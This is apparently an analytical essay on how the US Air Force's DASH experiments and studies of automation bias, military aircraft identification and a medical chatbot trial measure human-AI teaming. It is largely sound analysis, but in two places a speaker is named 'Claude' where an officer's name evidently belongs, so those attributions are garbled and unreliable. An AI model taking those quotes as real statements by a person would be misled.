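DASH-3 required complete courses of action, which for a bomber strike means choosing a route and then arranging the refueling, reconnaissance, cyber support and suppression of air defenses that the route needs. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that crews took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took under a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

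Ohlund described the tools as "up to 90% faster", a smaller improvement than the other figures imply. Going from 19 minutes to under one minute is a cut of about 95%, while a 90% cut would leave nearly two minutes. He may have been describing a different tool or a longer stretch of the process.

The 97% and 48% figures come from the two arms working separately. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. If crews had to supply the other 20%, the important measures are the quality of the finished plans and the time it took to finish them, and the Air Force published neither. It also did not say who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

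Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. First, he said, the organizers had deliberately pushed the crews outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

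Some of the problems were more familiar, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. The Air Force could check how much unfamiliarity mattered by splitting the crews' 48% average by type of problem. For example, if half the plans were for familiar problems, crews could have averaged 48% by getting 80% of those right and 16% of the others. The software would then be a great help with unfamiliar problems, such as drifting naval vessels and strange radio signals, but perhaps not much help with airstrikes.

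The crews also had to work without their usual systems and data, because both are classified. They got unclassified approximations and about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of missile and jammer performance. The software got the same documents. Crews forgot or misremembered the figures under pressure, whereas "the computer does not forget", as Ohlund put it. The software's advantage here would matter in a war where crews faced unfamiliar weapons. But DASH-3 partly measured how well people memorize a briefing, and crews would have less to memorize in their own jobs.

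The developers of the 97% tool had also normalized the figures, adjusted the spreadsheets and "translated all the narratives" by hand into a form their program could use. The published planning time of under a minute presumably leaves out this work. In a real operation, new information would keep arriving in its original formats, and someone would have to keep translating it. A fairer test would give the crews the cleaned-up data too.

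The Air Force compared the best software tool with a typical crew, and selecting the top scorer tends to inflate its result. If six tools each produced viable plans 80% of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average just under 90% by luck alone. Luck of this size can't explain a gap of 49 points, so the best tool very probably did beat these crews on these problems. But its 97% score is little evidence of how well the other tools performed. A like-for-like comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

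Weather is a further complication, given what had gone wrong in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include it, so staff manually announced its effects, such as a closed airfield or a delayed flight. A program can easily obey such explicit instructions without knowing that cloud blinds an infrared seeker, so the announcements did not test that knowledge. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, but this covers only invented or irrelevant output, and a plan that uses real, correctly described weapons can still fail because of cloud.

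Most of these problems favor the software, but the short development time works against it, since the companies could improve their tools later. Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use.

### MASH and the effect of practice

MASH linked the three tasks. One program recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the forces that could carry them out, and a third added supporting aircraft and other help. Each of the three programs in a chain came from a different company, and the Air Force Research Laboratory built an "orchestrator" to pass data between them. Space Force officers, known as Guardians, joined the crews for the first time.

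Linking the programs showed that they could work together, a useful result for systems integration, but it also gives errors more chances to spread. If each of the three programs is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrects anything in between, the final plan will be right about 91% of the time (0.97³). At 70% each, the figure would be 34%. An operator who checks the first program's output could prevent many of these failures, but one who sees only the final plan may not be able to tell which step went wrong.

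The organizers also gave every company's software the same screen layout, so crews had less to learn. The shared layout also makes it easier to swap one program for another. But an operator who has learned where one program fails needs to know when another has replaced it, and an identical screen could hide the change.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of MASH was still under way and that early trends resembled those of previous events (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). The only figure came from Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier but completed five or six with the tool.

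Sochia's comparison is the right kind, since it compares people using the tool with people working without it. But he was comparing the crew with itself a week earlier, and a crew that spends a week on similar problems should get faster with any equipment. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley reports a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans in the second week. The laboratory's project lead credited changes that developers made after hearing from operators, but practice would also have produced an increase.

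Practice also affects the seven-fold figure from DASH-1, because crews always worked without the tools first. In the Navy's TADMUS experiment, researchers addressed this problem by varying the order of the aided and unaided runs. DASH cannot fully do the same because the tools do not exist when the event begins, but it could repeat the unaided run at the end. Suppose a crew takes 16 minutes per problem at the start, two minutes with the tool, and eight minutes in a final run without it. Practice would have doubled the crew's speed, so the tool would have made it four times faster, not eight. Runs in DASH-2 lasted 45 minutes, so this check would take less than an hour of a two-week event.

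Developers also watched the crews, sat beside them during trial runs and adjusted their code to scenarios much like the final ones. This is a sensible way to build software, but it means the final score partly reflects how well a tool fits one style of scenario. The Pentagon's manual for operational tests, which does not govern experiments like DASH, requires cases that developers have never seen. A few new scenarios on the last day of DASH would serve the same purpose.

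### Workload without numbers

The series aims partly to reduce the demands on operators. Ohlund described the companies' task as shifting the "cognitive load" from the human to the computer. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected workload data in DASH-2, and a photograph by Henley shows its specialists analyzing more at the July 2026 event. The Air Force has not published a workload score from either event or named the questionnaire or sensor it used.

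The published conclusion comes from Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for DASH, who said the July event had shown that operators have more mental capacity to spare when people and software work together well (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). That is plausible, but the freed time may go to extra work. According to Sochia, his team used the tool to do more taskings in the same hour. At five or six an hour, a crew can give each about 10 minutes of attention instead of nearly an hour. Workload could be just as high as before, with less checking of each plan.

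The July event probably produced better evidence than the earlier events. A Guardian led the crew, and the laboratory's software tracked the crew's progress in real time, both in baseline runs and in runs with the companies' tools. Those records should make it possible to compare how people performed with and without the tools.

The quality of the crews' decisions will be harder to judge. Ohlund says the experiments now present ambiguous problems in which crews must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Scoring plans as valid or invalid will not show much about how well crews weigh those trade-offs. Judges could instead compare pairs of plans for the same problem, one from an aided crew and one from an unaided crew, without knowing which is which.

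### The case for quick experiments

The organizers reasonably answer many of these criticisms by saying that DASH was never meant to certify anything. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the squadron's director of operations, told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, while his unit goes in "expecting to unlock new things". Others then make sure the software is ready for use. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who devised the 52-decision model, said his team were "not professional scientists" but were trying to apply the scientific method.

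The failures in DASH-2 were useful because they showed the Air Force, in two weeks and without risk to anyone, that it had left out weather, that the tools had trouble with its message formats, and that companies needed its data earlier. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said the event made him consider space and naval forces that he would not have thought of, and that he lacked the training to use them fully. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this gap in training.

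Quick experiments also involve operators while the design can still change, which Patriot's developers failed to do. The unclassified setting lets small companies and allies take part without months of security approvals. The Air Force wants to use the results to write better requirements. Finney said the aim was to show that a process had improved, not that one vendor was better than another.

A rough comparison of crews before and after is good enough for deciding whether to develop a tool further. A tool that turns a 16-minute job into a one-minute job is worth more development even if practice accounts for half the gain. The same numbers become a problem when officials use them as evidence about performance in war. Zall said that DASH-2 "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical", and Ohlund presented the DASH-3 figures as a dramatic improvement in speed and quality. Claude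 was more careful, saying that there had been no time to build in "all the checks and balances" and that real development would take longer than two weeks.

### Frank Kendall's argument for letting the machine decide

If the software's plans are 97% viable and the crew's are 48%, readers may ask why the crew is needed. At a public discussion in July 2026, Frank Kendall, secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, argued more generally that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the military should "let the AI do it" (Military Times, *Let the AI do it*, 2026). Software does not get tired or afraid. He gave the example of a rifleman on a range deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets, a job he expects AI to do perfectly.

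Kendall has flown in an F-16 under AI control, in a contest against one flown by a human pilot. Defense One (2024) reports that the AI was roughly even with the pilot, who had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. Kendall concluded that a less experienced pilot would have lost.

He attached three strict conditions: the military has to be confident that the software is better, it has to test that the software does what it should, and the software has to start out better than people at their best. DASH-3 does not meet the last condition. Its crews were much closer to their worst, because they were deliberately put under stress and worked on unfamiliar problems without their own systems or data.

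His argument also needs the third arm. Beating the person alone is a reason to use the software, but removing the person makes sense only if the software alone beats the person *with* the software. The team-accuracy formula gives the dividing line. With *a* as the share of plans the tool gets right, the crew improves on the tool only if

**(1 − a) × c > a × (1 − s)**

A crew adds value when it fixes more of the tool's bad plans than it spoils good ones. If the tool is right 70% of the time, as one was in DASH-2, a crew that fixes half of the bad plans adds value as long as it spoils fewer than about 21% of the good ones. If the tool is right 97% of the time, the limit is about 1.5%. A crew that gets fewer than half of its own plans right would probably struggle to stay under that limit. On accuracy alone, the case for removing the operator therefore becomes much stronger as tools improve.

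Kendall has proposed intensive simulations that would supply the missing numbers by monitoring operators, recording their decisions and establishing whether their interventions were necessary. Necessary interventions raise *c*, and unnecessary ones lower *s*.

The formula treats all mistakes as equal, but in war some are worse than others. A crew that spoils ten good plans by delaying them but stops one attack on a hospital has lowered its accuracy, yet may well have been worth having. The rifle range and the dogfight also make the problem look easier than it is, because range staff know which targets are hostile and the winner of a dogfight is soon obvious. A course of action is harder to judge because it can look sound, pass every viability check and still serve the wrong objective.

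Many of the officers involved want to keep a person in the decision. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Finney said a human would always be the final decision-maker, and Claude expected that at some point a person would have to decide that "this is the right thing to do". Both were speaking before Kendall. Kendall accepts the legal side of their position. In 2023, as secretary, he said that laws apply to people, not machines, and the challenge was to hold people accountable for what AI does, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. If nobody approves an individual attack, whoever tested the software and authorized its use would have to be held accountable, which makes the quality of the test more important.

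Keeping a person in the decision helps only if that person can judge it. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A year earlier, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-network programs, had suggested a remedy, which was to limit AI to narrow uses in which operators still have a good intuition of what the answer should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). DASH-3 instead used problems about which most of the crews had little intuition.

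There are also intermediate options between keeping and removing the operator. Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps to build the decision, from one "on the loop", who makes the final choice after the computer has made and ranked all the recommendations. An officer who picks from the top five of 300 ranked options is the final decision-maker by Finney's standard, but the software has already excluded the other 295. Testers could find out how much that officer is deciding by sometimes placing a bad plan first on the list and a good one fourth.

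## Aircraft identification with AI advice: experiments on reliance

The published DASH results do not show how often crews accepted a bad plan. Other researchers have measured this error directly, using simpler tasks in which they control whether the advice is right. To learn who relies on AI too much and who relies on it too little, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones with advice from an AI or a human analyst.

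### Nine thousand civilians, ten aircraft each

The sample had about 1,000 people from each of nine countries. In Australia, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United States it represented the whole adult population, and in China and Russia it represented urban adults.

Participants learned to recognize aircraft by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They practiced on five aircraft, with no time limit and with feedback after each answer. The task was hard for them, and they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

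Participants then identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Every aircraft was partly hidden, and in the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden. After most answers, a "team member" recommended an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. In about one trial in nine there was no advice, and the first answer stood. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still in testing and training.

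The computer chose at random whether the advice was right, so even the "extensively tested" adviser was right only about half the time. Participants could not discover this because they got no feedback after the practice round.

People changed their answer on 23% of the trials with advice. Advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of anyone's first answers, so if people changed only when the adviser disagreed with them, they changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements.

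Horowitz and Kahn's regressions show how several factors shifted the switching rate, in percentage points:

| Factor | With AI advice | With a human analyst's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harder aircraft instead of easier ones | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Adviser described as extensively tested | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Each additional practice aircraft identified correctly | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Participant is a woman | +3.5 | +3.4 |

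These effects are modest. The description of the AI's testing mainly affected people who already trusted AI more than average, so briefing operators on an aid's test record may have little effect on sceptical operators.

The paper also reports that AI advice raised switching by 4.5 points. This may not show a bias toward machines, because the comparison group seems to include the 10,002 trials without advice, in which nobody could switch. Including those trials would have produced a gap of about 4.6 points even if people had switched on exactly 23% of trials with either adviser. When Horowitz and Kahn compared the advisers directly, people switched more for the human if both were well tested, and more for the AI if both were still in testing.

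### What a changed answer shows

A switching rate, like the rate at which people follow an aid, does not determine how good their decisions are. Suppose two officers each change their answer on 25 of 100 contacts. The first corrects 20 mistakes and changes 5 right answers to wrong ones, so she gains 15 correct identifications. The second corrects 5 mistakes and changes 20 right answers to wrong ones, so he loses 15. In the team-accuracy formula, switching toward right advice raises *s* and switching toward wrong advice lowers *c*, so a tester who counts both kinds of switch together cannot tell these officers apart.

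Horowitz and Kahn's best-known finding relates people's background in AI to how often they switched their answers after AI advice. They scored each person's background from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25% for people with some background, and fell to 16% for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. In their view, novices are averse to algorithms, people with a little knowledge rely on them too much, and knowledgeable people rely on them about the right amount.

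The curve shows that background affects willingness to switch, but not how often people should switch. The novices' 20% switching rate could be too low or too high, depending on which answers they changed. The drop at the highest scores is also less certain than it looks. The published coefficients give 16% only for a perfect score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9, where they give about 19%. Very few participants scored near the top, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

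A chart in the paper's appendix provides better evidence because it separates good switches from bad ones. Among people who had done poorly during practice, about half of the switches by those with little AI background corrected a mistake, and the other half replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70% of switches were corrections. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people decide when to defer to the AI, at least if they are weak at the task. The chart leaves out people who should have switched and did not, so it doesn't measure under-reliance.

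### From civilians to cadets

Horowitz and Kahn argued that a public survey was suitable because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. They later tested that assumption with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, they had 236 cadets do the same task in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

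The cadets correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the civilians. On the easier aircraft, which people could identify by looking carefully, wrong AI advice led cadets to drop a right answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for civilians. The real difference in resistance to wrong advice was probably larger, because people can only drop a right answer if they start with one, and the cadets started with more.

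The cadets switched little more than half as often as their civilian peers, although the curve fitted to the civilians' data predicts that they would switch more. That curve peaks at an AI background score of about 0.42. The cadets averaged 0.41, on a slightly different version of the score, and their civilian peers averaged 0.25.

It is uncertain why the cadets did better than the civilians. The researchers suggest military education and training with AI, but the cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, and ChatGPT was released in between. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. The difference in performance remained after controlling for sex, age, practice scores and AI background. But because all the cadets attended the US military academy at West Point, statistical controls cannot separate the effect of its teaching from that of its admissions policy.

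The paper also reports that "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, was about equally common in the two groups, at 44% and 45% of trials. The trial counts suggest that these figures overstate how often participants rejected correct advice. Cadets had 516 trials with AI advice on the easier aircraft, and the advice should have been right on about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 cases of aversion, which would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. More likely, cadets had already given the right answer in most of these cases and had nothing to change. At their practice accuracy, that alone would account for about 200 of the 229. To measure under-reliance, a tester should count only the cases in which the operator starts out wrong and the aid is right.

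For a fielded aid, a civilian survey is therefore a cheap way to find a confusing display, but it gives poor estimates of *c*. In this task, it would have overstated the cadets' errors by a factor of two.

### Trainee officers and serving personnel

Cadets are not experienced officers, and the few experiments on other military groups measured different things:

| Participants | Task | Main result |
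|---|---|---|
| 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire, with right, wrong or no AI labels | Labels made no detectable difference |
| 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or reject strikes | Less willing to approve when the information came from an AI aid |
| Officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges | Rate hypothetical AI systems | Trust depended on use, precision, human control and oversight |

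The Australian experiment comes closest to a team test. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put trainees in charge of a simulated remote weapon protecting soldiers on patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a camera. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. In one of the two sets of clips, what the stranger was carrying strongly affected how often trainees decided correctly. The labels, whether right or wrong, had no significant effect in either set.

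Unlike Patriot crews in 2003, the trainees could see the rifle or camera themselves and had been warned that the labels might be wrong. The sample was also too small to rule out a useful effect. For one set of clips, the results are consistent with correct labels doing anything from cutting the odds of a good decision by about a quarter to more than tripling them.

The Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a much more realistic aid, a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" across two experiments, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky adds that the gap between human and AI sources disappeared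 when participants got more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is good evidence that military personnel do not simply approve whatever a computer recommends. But a lower approval rate for AI-sourced strikes does not show that people catch the AI's mistakes. An officer could reject a fifth of the AI's sound recommendations and still approve most of its unsound ones. Likewise, an explanation that raises approval helps only if it raises approval of sound strikes more than of unsound ones.

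Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied what senior officers want from AI before they will trust it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports his October 2023 conjoint survey, a method that presents hypothetical systems with randomly varied features and estimates how much each feature changes people's answers. Officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its use was non-lethal, when it was precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reports that service members overall questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a comparable power.

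These officers will influence which systems the military adopts, so their doubts matter. But like any trust questionnaire, the survey is limited because it records what officers say about an imagined system, which may differ from what they do with a real one. For example, an officer who insists on human control may still miss a wrong label when tired.

Experience does not necessarily solve this problem. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to omission errors, where a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning. The aircraft task could not measure such errors because every participant had to classify every aircraft. But on a ship, an officer may never look at a contact that the aid did not flag. Seeded errors should therefore include hostile contacts that the aid fails to flag as well as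 harmless ones that it labels hostile.

The error rate in these experiments may also make people look more careful than they would be with a good aid. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An officer who has seen 300 correct labels in a row may trust the next one more than a student who has just heard that the labels may be wrong. Filling a test with errors gives a precise estimate of *c*, but it may also make the officers being tested unusually suspicious.

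### Fast advice against accurate advice

The timing of advice may also affect whether people check it. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched the view from a drone flying over dark countryside. They had 2.5 seconds to classify each object as a target or a non-target. A marker around the object turned red or blue to show the AI's judgment. One version of the AI answered instantly and was right 78% of the time, while the other took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

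The published accuracies can go straight into the team-accuracy formula:

| | Fast aid | Slow aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right (*a*) | 78% | 90% |
| Person is right when the aid is right (*s*) | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Person is right when the aid is wrong (*c*) | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Team accuracy | 79.0% | 87.4% |

Team accuracy was 8.4 points higher with the slower aid. If the fast aid had been right 90% of the time and people had used it in the same way, team accuracy would have been 83.4%. About half of the difference therefore comes from the aids' reliability and half from how people used them. People with the slow aid were still slightly less accurate than the aid alone.

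Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice caused "blind compliance", while delayed advice gave people time to form their own view and notice a conflict. Their term is too strong, because people who blindly followed wrong advice would have scored close to zero, not 50%. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of timing, because the slow aid was more reliable and some people may have answered before its advice appeared. Separating these causes would take two more versions, a fast aid that is right 90% of the time and a slow one that is right 78% of the time. The estimate of *c* is also rough, because each person received only about 15 wrong recommendations from the slow aid.

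The explanation is still plausible. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the advice also followed fewer of the AI's mistakes. Tests of a fielded aid should therefore reproduce its real delay, because a mock-up that shows recorded labels instantly may measure a different *c* from the one that will occur on the ship.

Baker and colleagues also combined the individual answers into simulated groups. When the fast aid was wrong, groups of eight were only 74% accurate, because many members had made the same mistake. With the slow aid they reached 100%, but all these groups reused the same 17 people and the same few errors, so the exact figures mean little. The shared mistakes are a more useful finding, because a second officer who sees the same wrong label at the same moment is a weaker check than one who looks at the radar picture first.

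### Losses blamed on the wrong adviser

In all these experiments, each recommendation led to one decision. But a commander may follow a dozen recommendations from several programs and learn only later that the battle went badly. Parakh and Feigh studied this with a naval video game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026). Each of their 26 participants, all video-game players, commanded five aircraft in six games of up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI recommended how many aircraft should defend the participant's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's.

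Both advisers were imperfect, but the timing of the defense affected the score much more than the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defensive AI tended to recommend sending them immediately and in batches. After a bad game, many players delayed their attack in the next game and left their defense unchanged. The link between bad results and changes in attack timing was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002).

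Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since they inferred blame from how people played. Holding back attackers also keeps aircraft in reserve, which is a reasonable response to a loss even if it is not the best one. With 26 people playing six games each, there were at most 130 chances to see a change from one game to the next. The experiment does show that players often corrected something other than the main cause of their losses.

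The same thing could easily happen with the linked planning programs in MASH, where the first of three tools may be the source of a bad final plan. Testers can check by asking operators after each run which recommendation did the most damage, then comparing their answers with the log. If operators often choose the wrong one, developers who act on their complaints will fix the wrong program. In that case, training should give feedback on each recommendation as well as on the outcome.

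### Two AIs that disagree

When two aids give different answers, the operator has to choose between them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and worked with a changing selection of 16 AI systems. On each of 1,440 question parts, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. A team that always chose the better of the two AIs, which nobody could do in practice, would have scored 77.6%.

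Teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt a right AI answer 3.9% of the time. Both kinds of reliance error were much rarer than in the aircraft experiments, probably because trivia experts often know whether they know something.

Agreement between the AIs strongly influenced teams' answers. When both gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of them was right. The most harmful combination was one AI repeating the team's mistake while the other gave the right answer, which teams then failed to adopt 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a right one more than 10% of the time.

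Confidence scores did not help much. When teams relied on them to revise an answer, they were right 52.3% of the time. But during the tournament, teams got better at choosing the right AI when their AIs disagreed, improving from 27% of cases to 75%. Operators may therefore need several sessions with a pair of aids before a test can show how well they choose between them.

Agreement between two aids is weak evidence that they are right if both share a source of error, such as training data or a sensor. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile probably shared one. A test of paired aids should include contacts that both aids get wrong, and contacts where one aid is right and the other supports the officer's mistaken first impression. Testers can identify the second kind only if they record the officer's judgment before the advice appears.

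## Medical experiments comparing the model, the person and the pair

Medical researchers have published many experiments that score the person, the aid and the pair on the same cases, while armed forces have published very few. Medical cases are rarely secret, panels of doctors can agree on the right answers in advance, and journals expect a control group. Clinical work also resembles a watch officer's in some ways, because a doctor or nurse must interpret incomplete signs and decide what to do while other patients wait.

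The pairs in these experiments have often done worse than the AI's own scores would suggest. In one experiment, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In another, doctors with a language model did only slightly better on diagnosis problems than doctors without one, and the model alone beat both groups. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites both results and reports a large new trial of whether members of the public make better decisions about their health when they can consult a chatbot.

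### A trial with 1,298 people

The researchers, most of them at Oxford, worked with doctors to write ten scenarios. Each describes an everyday illness, with some irrelevant details, and comes with two questions: which service the patient needs, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions led to that choice. Three doctors agreed on the right service for each scenario. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

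Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also put the same scenarios and questions directly to the models.

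| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a chatbot | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | At most about 48% (estimate) | No detectable difference from chatbot users |

The estimate for the control group comes from its odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbot users' rate of 34.5% corresponds to odds of about 0.53 (0.345 ÷ 0.655). Multiplying by 1.76 gives odds of about 0.93, or a rate of about 48%.

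People with a chatbot were worse at naming what might be wrong than people who mostly searched the web, and no better at choosing a service. About 43% of the service choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the patient needed, which is usually the more dangerous mistake.

The gap between 95% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much of the models' knowledge people failed to use. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about services is a fairer comparison because it allows only one answer. The models averaged 56% on that question, about 13 points more than the people using them.

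Participants earned £2.25 for working through imaginary illnesses, and real patients might have tried harder. But the control group got the same pay and scenarios, so low motivation does not easily explain why the chatbot users did worse. The control group also had help from the tools people already use, so the trial does not show that a chatbot is worse than no help at all. It shows how a new aid compares with existing tools, which a commander replacing an existing system would want to know.

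### Where the right answers disappeared

Bean and colleagues checked whether a relevant condition came up at any point in the conversations. This makes it possible to follow the right answer from the model to the user's final response:

| Chatbot | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a user | Relevant conditions per user's final answer (95% interval) |
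|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |

On average, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Users named one in at most 34.5% of their final answers, a further drop of at least 34 points. Even if every correct final answer had come from the chatbot, users would have used its correct suggestions only about half the time (34.5 ÷ 68.6).

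The chatbots also rank differently across the three columns. Llama 3 did best alone, Command R+ named a relevant condition most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users gave the best answers. Chance could explain some of the small differences in the last two columns. Someone who chose a chatbot by how well it did alone would have picked Llama 3, but these results give no reason to expect its users to do better than users of the other two.

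The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

The chatbots also made mistakes of their own. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. One recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In the worst example, two users described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

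Users then had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. A few users handled the chatbot skillfully, such as one who seems to have held back a symptom to test its suggestions later.

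A better model would have done little to reduce either loss. If a model went from naming a relevant condition 95% of the time to 100%, and users lost the same proportion as before, their score would rise by less than two percentage points. If users adopted every correct suggestion already on their screens, their score would roughly double.

Conversations also complicate the team-accuracy formula. Here *a* depended on what the user typed, so the 95% from the model-alone test was the wrong value for it. When operators question an aid in their own words, testers have to score the advice each operator received.

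### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test medical models on exam questions or simulated patients because this is much cheaper than testing with real users. After registering the trial's plan, Bean and colleagues added both kinds of test to see whether either would have predicted the trial's result.

The researchers selected 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people using the same model did on the matching scenario. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the questions right while fewer than 20% of its users answered the scenario correctly.

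The researchers simulated patients by having GPT-4o play a person with no medical knowledge who had read a scenario and wanted help from one of the chatbots. They ran 300 of these conversations.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real users | Below 34.5% | About 43% |

The simulation reproduced more than half of the drop in performance at naming conditions, so a developer who ran it would have learned that conversation loses information. But it showed no drop in choosing a service, where real users did much worse than the models.

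Simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios would cause real users trouble. When simulated users scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored on average only two to three points higher at choosing a service and about the same at naming conditions. Perfect prediction would have given a ten-point difference on both. These estimates are rough because each rests on ten scenarios, but even the widest uncertainty range reaches only about six points. The simulated users were also far too consistent. For 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten runs chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one.

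One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient is given the whole scenario and summarizes it competently. Real users may get bored, forget a symptom or ask only whether the pain could be stress. A newer model with better instructions might imitate these habits, but researchers would need to compare it with real users to find out whether it did so accurately.

Military testers will also be tempted to use simulated officers in place of real ones, because officers' time is scarce and simulated officers cost almost nothing. They could reasonably use simulated officers to find confusing replies and software faults before testing with real officers, but they should not use them to estimate how often officers catch the aid's mistakes.

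### Newer models, tested against doctors

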